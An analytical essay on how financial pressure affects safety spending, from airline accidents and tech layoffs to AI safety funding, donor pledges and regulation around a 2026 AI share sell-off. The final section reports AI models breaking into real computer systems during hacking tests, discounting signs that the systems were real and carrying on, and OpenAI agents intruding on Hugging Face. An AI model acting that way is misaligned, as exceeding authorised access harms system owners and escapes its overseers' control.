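
The cuts may not save money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a firm's value falls by 6.1 percent when its injury rate rises by one standard deviation, or roughly $99,000 for each additional injury. They warn against relying on the $99,000 figure because it rests on many assumptions.

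Pressure from lenders seems to be part of the cause. Loan contracts often set conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and if a firm breaks one, the lender can demand changes. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), injuries and illnesses rise after lenders step in. Earlier research mostly found that lenders' supervision improves how firms are run, but a lender that wants its money back cares more about lower costs than about workers' safety.

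### Recalls

Workers can sometimes see a danger and demand higher pay for it, but customers usually can't see a fault in a product. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American firms with more debt, or closer to failure, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. As in the research on injuries, firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis did worse. Evidence from two sudden losses of cash that hit whole industries supported the same conclusion. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful firm may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. But firms short of money have the most reason to avoid the cost of a recall, so recall data probably understate the effect.

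### Airlines

Airlines are useful for studying safety because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data on 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It estimated an airline's expected accidents in a year as its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate. That rate depended on the airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year, as well as the length of its flights, its experience and where it flew. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of the accidents being counted couldn't have reduced it.

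An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. The main estimate is only borderline statistically significant because accidents are so rare. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the link is unlikely to come only from good managers being good at both profits and safety.

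Small airlines accounted for most of the effect. For them, the same rise in profit went with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents, while large airlines showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to prove that size matters, but reports of less serious dangerous events, which were much more common, showed a significant difference between small and large airlines. Rose suggests that the largest airlines can raise money more easily, or that federal inspectors watch them more closely and leave them less freedom to cut.

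A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. As BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports, airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its target, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety to reach the target, but many small savings could have the same effect. An airline far below its target has less to gain from such savings, since they wouldn't be enough to reach it.

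Rose measured how profitable an airline was, and Madsen measured how far it was from its profit goal, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that mild financial pressure could harm safety more than severe financial trouble, at least in an industry with strict inspectors.

Service follows a similar pattern. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios found in 2013 that American airlines in financial distress lost more bags and ran late more often, but that service improved once they had filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing stops lenders from collecting their debts while the court supervises a reorganisation, so an airline can have more cash to spend on its flights after filing than just before. These findings concern service rather than safety, but if safety changes in the same way, a failing firm is most dangerous before it goes bankrupt.

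### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 downturn in technology shares is a more recent test. The Nasdaq index fell by a third that year as interest rates rose, and technology companies cut more than 400,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, according to Layoffs.fyi. Those laid off included trust and safety staff, who write and enforce the rules on abuse, fraud and illegal material, and AI ethics staff, who look for ways a company's software could treat people unfairly or harm them.

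The best figures are for Twitter. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with about $13 billion of loans that became the company's debt, and many advertisers then left. By April 2023, Musk said, the company had about 1,500 employees, down from just under 8,000. Australia's online safety regulator required Twitter, by then renamed X, to report how many safety staff it had before the purchase and at the end of May 2023.

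| Group at Twitter | Fall after the purchase |
|---|---|
| All employees | About 80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 30% |
| Contract moderators, who review posts | 12% |
| Moderators on Twitter's own staff | 52% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% |

Twitter protected its safety staff overall, mostly by keeping contractors, who made up most of them. It cut the safety engineers, who build the tools that find harmful posts, as deeply as the rest of the company. It also dismissed nearly all of a small team that had studied bias in its algorithms. Twitter needed to save money because of debt and falling revenue, but Musk also thought the old company had removed too many posts, so it's impossible to say how much of the cut was about money.

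Microsoft was not short of money when it closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. That January it had announced 10,000 job cuts, less than 5 percent of its staff, and a new investment in OpenAI that press reports put at $10 billion. The team's job was to turn the company's AI principles into product design. According to the newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its AI rules, and said the number of people working on responsible AI across the company grew from 350 to more than 400 during 2023.

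Google cut about 6 percent of its jobs in January 2023. Its Jigsaw unit, which makes tools against online harassment and extremism, reportedly lost at least a third of its staff.

Meta lost 64 percent of its market value in 2022. Its staff fell 24 percent, from about 87,300 in September 2022 to 66,200 a year later. In September 2022 it also closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who examined the possible harms of new products. But Meta continued to report that about 40,000 people, many of them contractors, worked on safety and security, and that it spent about $5 billion a year on the work. It has never given a detailed breakdown of these figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the work stayed the same.

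Across the four companies, the small teams that questioned products before release fared worst, and the large groups that handle complaints and illegal posts fared best. This fits Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation well, because a moderator's work is visible every day, while a harm that an ethics team prevents never appears in any report. The comparison is biased, though, because journalists noticed when a company closed a whole team but had no reason to write about the teams that survived.

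Madsen's study of airlines is a better guide to Microsoft, Google and Meta than the judgment-proof model, since all three could have paid almost any claim against them. Shareholders were pressing the three companies to show higher profits, and closing a small team was an easy way to save money with no short-term downside.

### What the companies rebuilt

Microsoft increased its total responsible AI staff while still cutting elsewhere, though it didn't bring back the ethics and society team. In January 2024 X announced a new safety centre in Austin, Texas, with plans to hire 100 moderators, mainly to work on the sexual exploitation of children. The announcement came days before X's chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee on that subject. By May the European Commission was asking X why its latest report showed almost 20 percent fewer moderators than the one before.

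By then, the EU's Digital Services Act had made it harder for large platforms to drop this work entirely. Since August 2023 it has required them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. Like the aviation inspectors in Rose's explanation, such a law can keep spending above a minimum, but X's cuts show that the minimum may be low.

Meta made its later cuts after its finances had recovered. Its shares nearly tripled in 2023, and that November it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most of the members to work on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. In January 2025, with its shares close to a record, it ended its programme of paying outside fact-checkers in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and gave no financial reason.

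## Where the money for AI safety comes from and how a crash would reach it

Microsoft, Google and Meta could afford the safety teams they closed or cut in 2022 and 2023. Many people who do AI safety work (research, testing, monitoring and policy work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm) have less secure funding. Some work for developers that still need investors' money, and many rely on grants from donors who own AI shares. A lasting fall in AI shares would affect both groups.

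### The sell-off of 2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reached a record share price on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had lost 47.5 percent, or more than $2.5 trillion, of its market value, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Over the same weeks the Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent, putting both in a correction.

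Investors mainly doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Credit was also tightening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left during a scandal, and the SEC was looking into the company's accounts. Nvidia had just reported surging demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast, so part of its fall had little to do with AI sales.

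Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public during this period. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. It then rose, gaining 15.86% on 30 November alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

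Other AI shares only partly recovered. Huang's return as chief executive helped the Nasdaq rise about 6 percent on 23 November, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008. On 1 December, Nvidia was about 34 percent below its record and the S&P 500 was 5.3 percent below its own.

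The selling resumed on 4 December. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent and the Nasdaq 2.4 percent, to 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly unchanged over two months and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12 percent an hour before the close, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

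Anthropic's shares touched $124.17 that day and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. They closed up 4.1 percent, according to *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), which works out at about $126. Part of the rise may have come from funds that copy the Nasdaq-100, which have to buy Anthropic's shares because the company joins the index on 21 December.

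AI funding hasn't collapsed yet. Anthropic made the largest initial public offering ever six weeks after Nvidia's shares peaked, whereas no internet firms were going public nine months after the Nasdaq's peak in 2000. But funding tends to fall later than share prices. Investment in British railways kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked, so two months of falling AI shares can't show whether funding will collapse. Companies that build data centres with borrowed money look the most exposed. Oracle, one of the biggest of them, closed on 4 December at its lowest share price in more than three years.

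### What developers spend

Developers probably pay for more AI safety work than anyone else, but they rarely publish what it costs, so any total would be a guess. They count most of it as general research, and some of it, such as testing a model before release, is also ordinary product work.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will mostly stay in-house, while a new charitable fund pays for other kinds of giving. The research will therefore still depend on the company's revenue and investors, as it did before the share sale. The $81.3 billion from that sale gives Anthropic more time to get through a crash, much as the money Amazon borrowed a month before the Nasdaq's peak helped it survive the internet crash. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public,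 so it would have less protection if private investors pulled back while its revenue was flat.

Firms tend to skimp on safety when they run low on cash, but a developer can also leave safety work short of resources during a boom. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team needed a lot of computing power because it had to train and test its own models.

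The team never got it. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for far smaller amounts. Both heads of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The exact amounts come from unnamed sources, but Leike's statement supports the main point. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $86 billion a year later, so the company wasn't short of money.

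Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promise would have mattered less as the company grew, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a developer's capacity doubles every year, an amount equal to 20 percent of the total in 2023 equals 10 percent in 2024 and 2.5 percent in 2026. To grow with the company, a promise would have to be a share of each year's capacity.

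OpenAI's product and safety teams wanted the same chips, and a crash would probably ease that kind of shortage. If AI chips became cheap to rent, as long-distance fibre did after the internet crash, researchers at universities and nonprofits could run experiments they can't afford now, as long as they still had grants to pay for them.

### Donors who own AI shares

Outside the companies, a few donors supply most of the money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up to give away their fortune. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. AI safety gets a fairly small part. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated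 in 2023 that it had received about $336 million of the first $2.8 billion, or 12 percent.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The step was admirable, but a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares would now directly reduce the nonprofit's assets.

Redwood Research, for example, is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group to investigate. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

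Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure in May, at least $37 billion. Both figures are projections from company valuations and cover giving to all causes, not only AI safety.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could be a much larger donor. Its assets were about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly shares in OpenAI and rights to buy more, according to an automated Chinese summary of its tax filing (产经前哨, 2026, *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？*). It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and then approved $1 billion of grants in eight months. Its first $25 billion will go partly to medical research and partly to protection against harm from AI.

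Since $1 billion is well under 1 percent of the foundation's assets, OpenAI could lose half its value without forcing the foundation to cut any grants. Raising cash is a bigger problem because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. The foundation has to find private buyers or persuade the company to buy shares back, and both would be hard in a crash.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total, into its Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff have pledged shares, which the company matches at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. The table values each of these commitments at the sale price and at the price on 4 December.

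| Promise | Value at $83 | Value at about $126 | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $107 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | $101 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' 80 percent | $112 billion | $170 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The staff figures are the least certain. They rest on an estimate by the news site *TechCrunch* that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would draw $53 billion from the company.

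The dates come from lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders from selling straight after a company goes public. Most of Anthropic's shareholders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November, or until the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, if that comes sooner. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before then. The founders must wait up to a year, though they can sell some shares after about 180 days.

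Nobody can hold the founders to their pledge. In its filing with the SEC, Anthropic calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company's matching scheme is firmer, but many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money on.

The Public Benefit Fund responds more than proportionally to a rising price. For every 50 percent that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, which *TechCrunch* puts at the sale price, the board may add another 2 percent of the company. At $124.50 the fund could therefore own about 7 percent of a company worth half as much again, and

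$$\frac{7\%}{5\%}\times 1.5 = 2.1$$

so its value would slightly more than double. The shares closed just above that level on 4 December, although Anthropic has yet to explain how it will measure these milestones. The arrangement makes the fund grow fastest in a boom, when AI safety groups have the least trouble finding donors.

### A worked example

Little of this wealth would reach AI safety groups in any one year. A rough estimate of yearly safety grants, $G$, multiplies five numbers:

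$$G = V \times s \times d \times p \times a$$

The example below uses only the founders' shares. The first and third inputs come from statements by the company and the founders, and the other three are illustrative assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $V$, value of the founders' shares at $83 | $140 billion | Follows from the pledge, since $112 billion is 80 percent of it |
| $s$, fraction they can sell | 25% | Assumption: lock-ups have partly ended, and a faster sale would push the price down |
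| $d$, fraction pledged to charity | 80% | The founders' stated intention |
| $p$, fraction of the donated money paid out each year | 10% | Assumption: twice the 5 percent that American law requires of private foundations |
| $a$, fraction of grants going to AI safety | 10% | Assumption: close to Coefficient Giving's 12 percent |

At the sale price, the founders could sell $35 billion of shares, and $28 billion of that would go to charity. Charities would receive $2.8 billion in a year, including $280 million for AI safety groups.

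| Case | Yearly grants for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Share price of about $126 | $425 million |
| Sale price, $83 | $280 million |
| Half the sale price, $41.50 | $140 million |
| Half the sale price, with $d$ and $p$ also halved | $35 million |

The crash in the third row is less alarming than it looks, because it would cancel much of a spending increase that hasn't happened yet. Even $140 million a year would be more than a third of everything Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety by 2023.

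The fourth row is the main danger, because a crash changes donors' behaviour as well as their wealth. Founders whose fortunes have halved may decide to keep more, or to wait for the price to recover before giving. These decisions compound the fall in price, so in that row half the price produces an eighth of the grants. A crash before the lock-ups end could be worse still, because $s$ would be close to zero, and so would the first year's grants.

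The assumptions may be generous. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", which suggests a payout below 10 percent. The fraction going to safety is also hard to predict, because many AI donors care about global poverty or animals, and Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund. But the example leaves out staff pledges, which on the same assumptions would add about $166 million a year at the sale price.

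The internet crash showed what can happen to a donor whose wealth is mostly in one technology company. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held much of its endowment in Hewlett-Packard shares. Its assets fell from about $13 billion at the peak to under $5 billion, and it cut its grants by more than half and laid off staff. Packard had saved for decades, while new AI safety groups that hire now based on gifts they expect in 2027 would have much smaller reserves in a crash.

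### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already lost a major funder to a crash. In February 2022 FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on long-term risks, chiefly from AI and pandemics. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments.

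The fund had almost no endowment, so it could give only what Bankman-Fried's companies supplied. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers had already left jobs or hired assistants because they expected the money.

Groups that had already received their money could have to return it. When an American company goes bankrupt, its new managers can sue to recover some payments it made in the previous two years, including money it gave away while it was insolvent. This is called a clawback. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good), agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research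 Center, which studies AI safety, chose to return a $1.25 million grant. In 2023 FTX's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

Emergency money arrived within weeks. Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost FTX grants to apply to it in November, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered fast decisions on small grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks, because it expected far more good applications than it could pay for, and then raised the standard for new grants. Its main funder, Moskovitz, had also lost money, since much of his fortune was in Meta shares, which had crashed that year. Grantees got help with their most urgent bills, but nobody replaced what the Future Fund had planned to spend.

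The rise in the value of the AI company Anthropic helped to repay FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The lesson is sensible, and AI safety has more donors than it did in 2022. But this only partly meets the test of lasting caution, because the new donors hold much the same asset and would all become poorer at the same time in a crash.

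Austin Chen, who runs a platform for funding charitable projects, raised this problem at a strategy meeting in October. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Both figures are only guesses, but an 80 percent fall would reduce the $280 million in the worked example to $56 million, even if donors' intentions did not change. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

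Another commenter thought this might not matter, because money for AI safety would do much less good after a crash. If shares crashed because AI had stopped improving, the most urgent dangers would be further off. But shares can also crash because interest rates rise or customers pay less than investors hoped, while the models keep improving. Most of the worries behind the 2026 sell-off are of this second kind. After such a crash, safety researchers would have as much work as before but less money for it.

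The obvious remedy is for donors to sell AI shares while the price is high and keep the proceeds in something safer. Moskovitz and Tallinn could start now, but most of Anthropic's staff can't until spring. Donors who sell miss out on gains if the shares keep rising, and those who think AI will transform the economy will be reluctant to sell. But even they should consider when their money would do the most good. A dollar of safety funding may be worth more in a year when other donors have stopped giving, which is a reason to give up some possible gains to have cash then.

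### Governments

Government money depends much less on share prices, but there isn't much of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the leading models and funds outside research, had about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress gave the American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Together, the three institutes get less in a year than the Future Fund committed in its first four months.

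A crash would reach government budgets slowly, through lower tax receipts. Governments usually set spending a year or more ahead, so a public institute could keep paying its staff even as grants from donors ran out. But some public programmes also rely on donors. Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money for a programme on the safety of machine learning systems that the US National Science Foundation began in 2023.

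Governments can also cut or redirect research without a crash, as DARPA did with speech recognition. In June 2025, during the AI boom, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on competitiveness.

A crash could make it easier for public institutes to hire. They recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers, and in a boom they can't match pay that includes shares whose value is multiplying. If those shares lost most of their value, the same £66 million would probably attract better people.

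## Would an AI crash slow the race or open a window for regulation?

A crash could affect AI safety even if every grant survived, because it could change how fast developers build stronger models, how they compete, who pays them, who owns them and which laws lawmakers will pass. Each change could help or harm safety, depending largely on why shares fell and how long money stays scarce.

### Slower progress and cheap chips

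If a crash left developers with less money, their models would probably improve more slowly, and safety researchers and governments would have more time to catch up. Developers improve models partly by training them on more chips, which costs more each year. In the Newsweek article *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $5.5 trillion on buildings and equipment by 2030. Most of the giant cloud providers now spend more than their operations bring in, and they increasingly borrow the difference. If lenders lost confidence, much of the building would stop.

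A slowdown could also feed on itself. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, published in 2025 by Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against AI companies, described how this could happen. If models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, developers cut costs, and the models improve even less.

But the chips in existing data centres would remain after a crash. Another commenter pointed out that developers can cut research and training at short notice, while a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself. A slump would therefore hurt the companies that rent out computing power more than the developers who rent it. The economist Dean Baker's figures in *The AI Bubble* (2026) fit this. By 23 November 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen 48 percent for the year and CoreWeave's 45 percent, and Oracle's bonds paid the high interest that investors demand from risky companies.

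A simple formula shows how cheap chips could offset a loss of money:

$$E=\frac{K\,a}{p}$$

$K$ is a developer's yearly spending on computing, $p$ is the price of a unit of computing, and $a$ is how much useful computing the developer's methods get from each unit, relative to today. $E$ is the useful computing the developer has. The figures below are invented.

| Case | $K$ | $p$ | $a$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
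| Today | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Boom continues for a year | 200 | 1 | 3 | 600 |
| Crash, cheap chips, methods keep improving | 50 | 0.4 | 3 | 375 |
| Crash, cheap chips, research slows | 50 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 188 |
| Crash, chips stay expensive, research slows | 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 75 |

In all three crashes, the developer ends up with less than if the boom had continued, but it ends up with less than it has today only in the last. So a crash would probably slow progress without stopping it.

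But cheap chips don't last as long as the fibre that telecom companies laid in the 1990s. Ellen expects the chips to stay useful for at least three years. If funding recovers within about that time, developers could get by on surplus chips and the slowdown would be small. If it takes longer, the chips will wear out or become obsolete, and nobody will have paid for enough new ones.

Ellen also worries about what researchers would do with cheap computing power. Once investors stopped pressing for new products, the researchers who remained could follow their own curiosity and might invent designs that need less computing and data. Ellen expected them to do so because they would see the current approach as a dead end. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so that part of the argument looks weaker now. But more efficient designs would still be a problem for regulators, who can count chips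 more easily than they can control ideas.

A crash is also a clumsy way to slow AI, because it cuts testing along with everything else. A deliberate slowdown could concentrate on the most dangerous work and leave safety research alone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, in which they asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. A bill responding to the statement would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

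### Whether a correction brings discipline

Croucher argues that a fall in prices would force technology companies to show that their spending will pay off and to choose projects more carefully. Slower construction might also ease public anger about data centres. Nvidia, which had invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Baker thinks a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts, so it would have been better if this one had burst a year earlier.

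Both arguments are about wasted money, but investors who demand profits sooner don't necessarily demand safer products. That pressure gives a company reason to cancel a data centre it doesn't need, but also to cut testing that brings in no revenue. Airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to target. Financial discipline would help safety if the people questioning the spending also asked about safety, for example if a bank refused to use AI agents that no outsider had tested.

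Croucher adds that a correction helps only if it doesn't turn into a credit crisis. The mildest correction might not slow AI for long either. The investment manager Richard Saperstein expects lower spending to "extend the cycle over a longer time period", so a small correction could give the boom more years to run.

### Rivals with less money

AI developers race because the first company to release a stronger model attracts customers, staff and investors. A crash could slow them down, because a developer loses less by testing for longer if its rivals can't afford to release much for a year. Microsoft halted work on Windows during a similar lull in 2002.

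On the other hand, a developer that is running out of money may need an impressive release to attract its next investor, and testing delays the release. Whether another month of testing is worthwhile for the company depends on whether

$$b > hV + \lambda c$$

The left side, $b$, is the loss the company expects to avoid by finding faults. On the right, $h$ is the chance that a rival releases first during that month, $V$ is what the company would lose if that happened, and $c$ is the direct cost of waiting. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 for a company with plenty of cash and higher for one that is short of it. These figures are invented too, with $c$ fixed at $100 million.

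| Case | $h$ | $V$ | $\lambda$ | Testing pays if it avoids losses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10% | $5 billion | 1 | $600 million |
| Crash, rivals slow down | 5% | $2 billion | 2 | $300 million |
| Crash, next funding depends on the release | 10% | $4 billion | 4 | $800 million |

In the second case the company tests for longer than in the boom, and in the third it tests for less time. A crash can also lower $b$ by leaving a company judgment-proof.

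So the effect depends mainly on whether the surviving developers have cash. Anthropic has cash from its share sale, so it would probably be closer to the second case. OpenAI still relies on private investors and its revenue has been flat, so it could be closer to the third. Even one desperate developer could restart the race, because its releases would raise $h$ for everyone else.

Rivals have also shown some willingness to cooperate without a crash. In September 2026, shortly before Nvidia's shares peaked, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House safety plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI at the end of November, during the sell-off. A limit on everyone's pace would suit a company whose revenue has stopped growing. But employees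 across the industry had asked for something similar in July, when money was plentiful, so the sell-off can't be the main reason for the idea.

### The case for waiting for a crash

Ellen thinks a crash is the best chance to restrict AI companies. Executives would be busy trying to keep their companies in business, and journalists who had praised the companies would turn against them. The public would be angry about the wasted money. Many groups already have complaints about AI, including artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some Christians and families whose relatives have appeared in faked images. Ellen hopes that together they could win restrictions that AI safety researchers could never win alone.

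There is good evidence that rich companies shape the rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim and his colleagues also expect the AI industry to spend far more on the 2028 elections than it did in 2026. A crash would leave companies with less to spend on lobbying and campaigns.

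Ellen prefers a market crash to a "warning shot", an AI accident that frightens people into acting. Nobody knows when such an accident will happen. A model that can cause one serious enough to convince everyone may already be too powerful to control easily, and the industry could still win support by promising safer versions. Ellen also doesn't want to wait until many people might die.

A crash might instead discredit the people who warned about AI. If the public decided that the technology had been hype, researchers who called it dangerous would look as foolish as its investors. Lawmakers would feel less urgency, and campaigners would lose money and morale. Ellen accepts much of this and expects people to ridicule talk of powerful AI after a crash. That is partly why Ellen wants donors to support a movement outside the AI safety community, which the post describes as insular.

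One commenter doubted that a crash would cause much outrage, arguing that the people who lost money would be investors who knew the risks and that everyone else would go on using AI. That seems too optimistic for a crash of this size, since Baker points out that ordinary pension savings and perhaps insurance policies depend on AI shares and debt. But angry savers usually ask governments to protect their savings rather than to regulate AI.

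The outcome probably depends most on what people think caused the crash. Warnings about the models would be hard to take seriously if shares fell because the models had stopped improving. If shares fell because companies had borrowed too much while their models kept getting stronger, the warnings would remain credible and the companies would have less influence. The 2026 sell-off looks more like the second case, so it is a fairly good test of Ellen's idea.

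### AI laws that did not wait for a crash

Several governments regulated AI during the boom, before Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October 2026. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

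These laws count against the idea that regulation has to wait for a crash. They don't refute Banner's finding that falls in share prices lead to new rules, because he studied rules on share trading. They also count against the claim that safety rules follow accidents, since no AI disaster came before the European or Californian law. Legislators acted on predictions of harm, as British MPs partly did when they set up railway inspection in 1840.

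Laws written during a boom may be weaker because the industry is powerful then. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. None of these laws has been through a crash and another boom, so nobody knows whether they will last.

### The break-ins of 2026

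In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models did so during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website.

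In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Bipartisan proposals on AI multiplied over the following week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The reasons that politicians and campaigners gave show what they were responding to.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Reason its backers gave |
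|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Rep. Suhas Subramanyam seeks rules on containing AI in the FRONTIER Act | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 13 September | Sen. Adam Schiff calls for legislation | Developers losing control of AI agents |
| 15 September | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal ask for a vote on a federal testing programme | "Rogue AI agent swarms" that hacked public systems |
| 16 September | Campaign groups ask the Senate for binding safety standards | The summer's incidents and whistleblowers |
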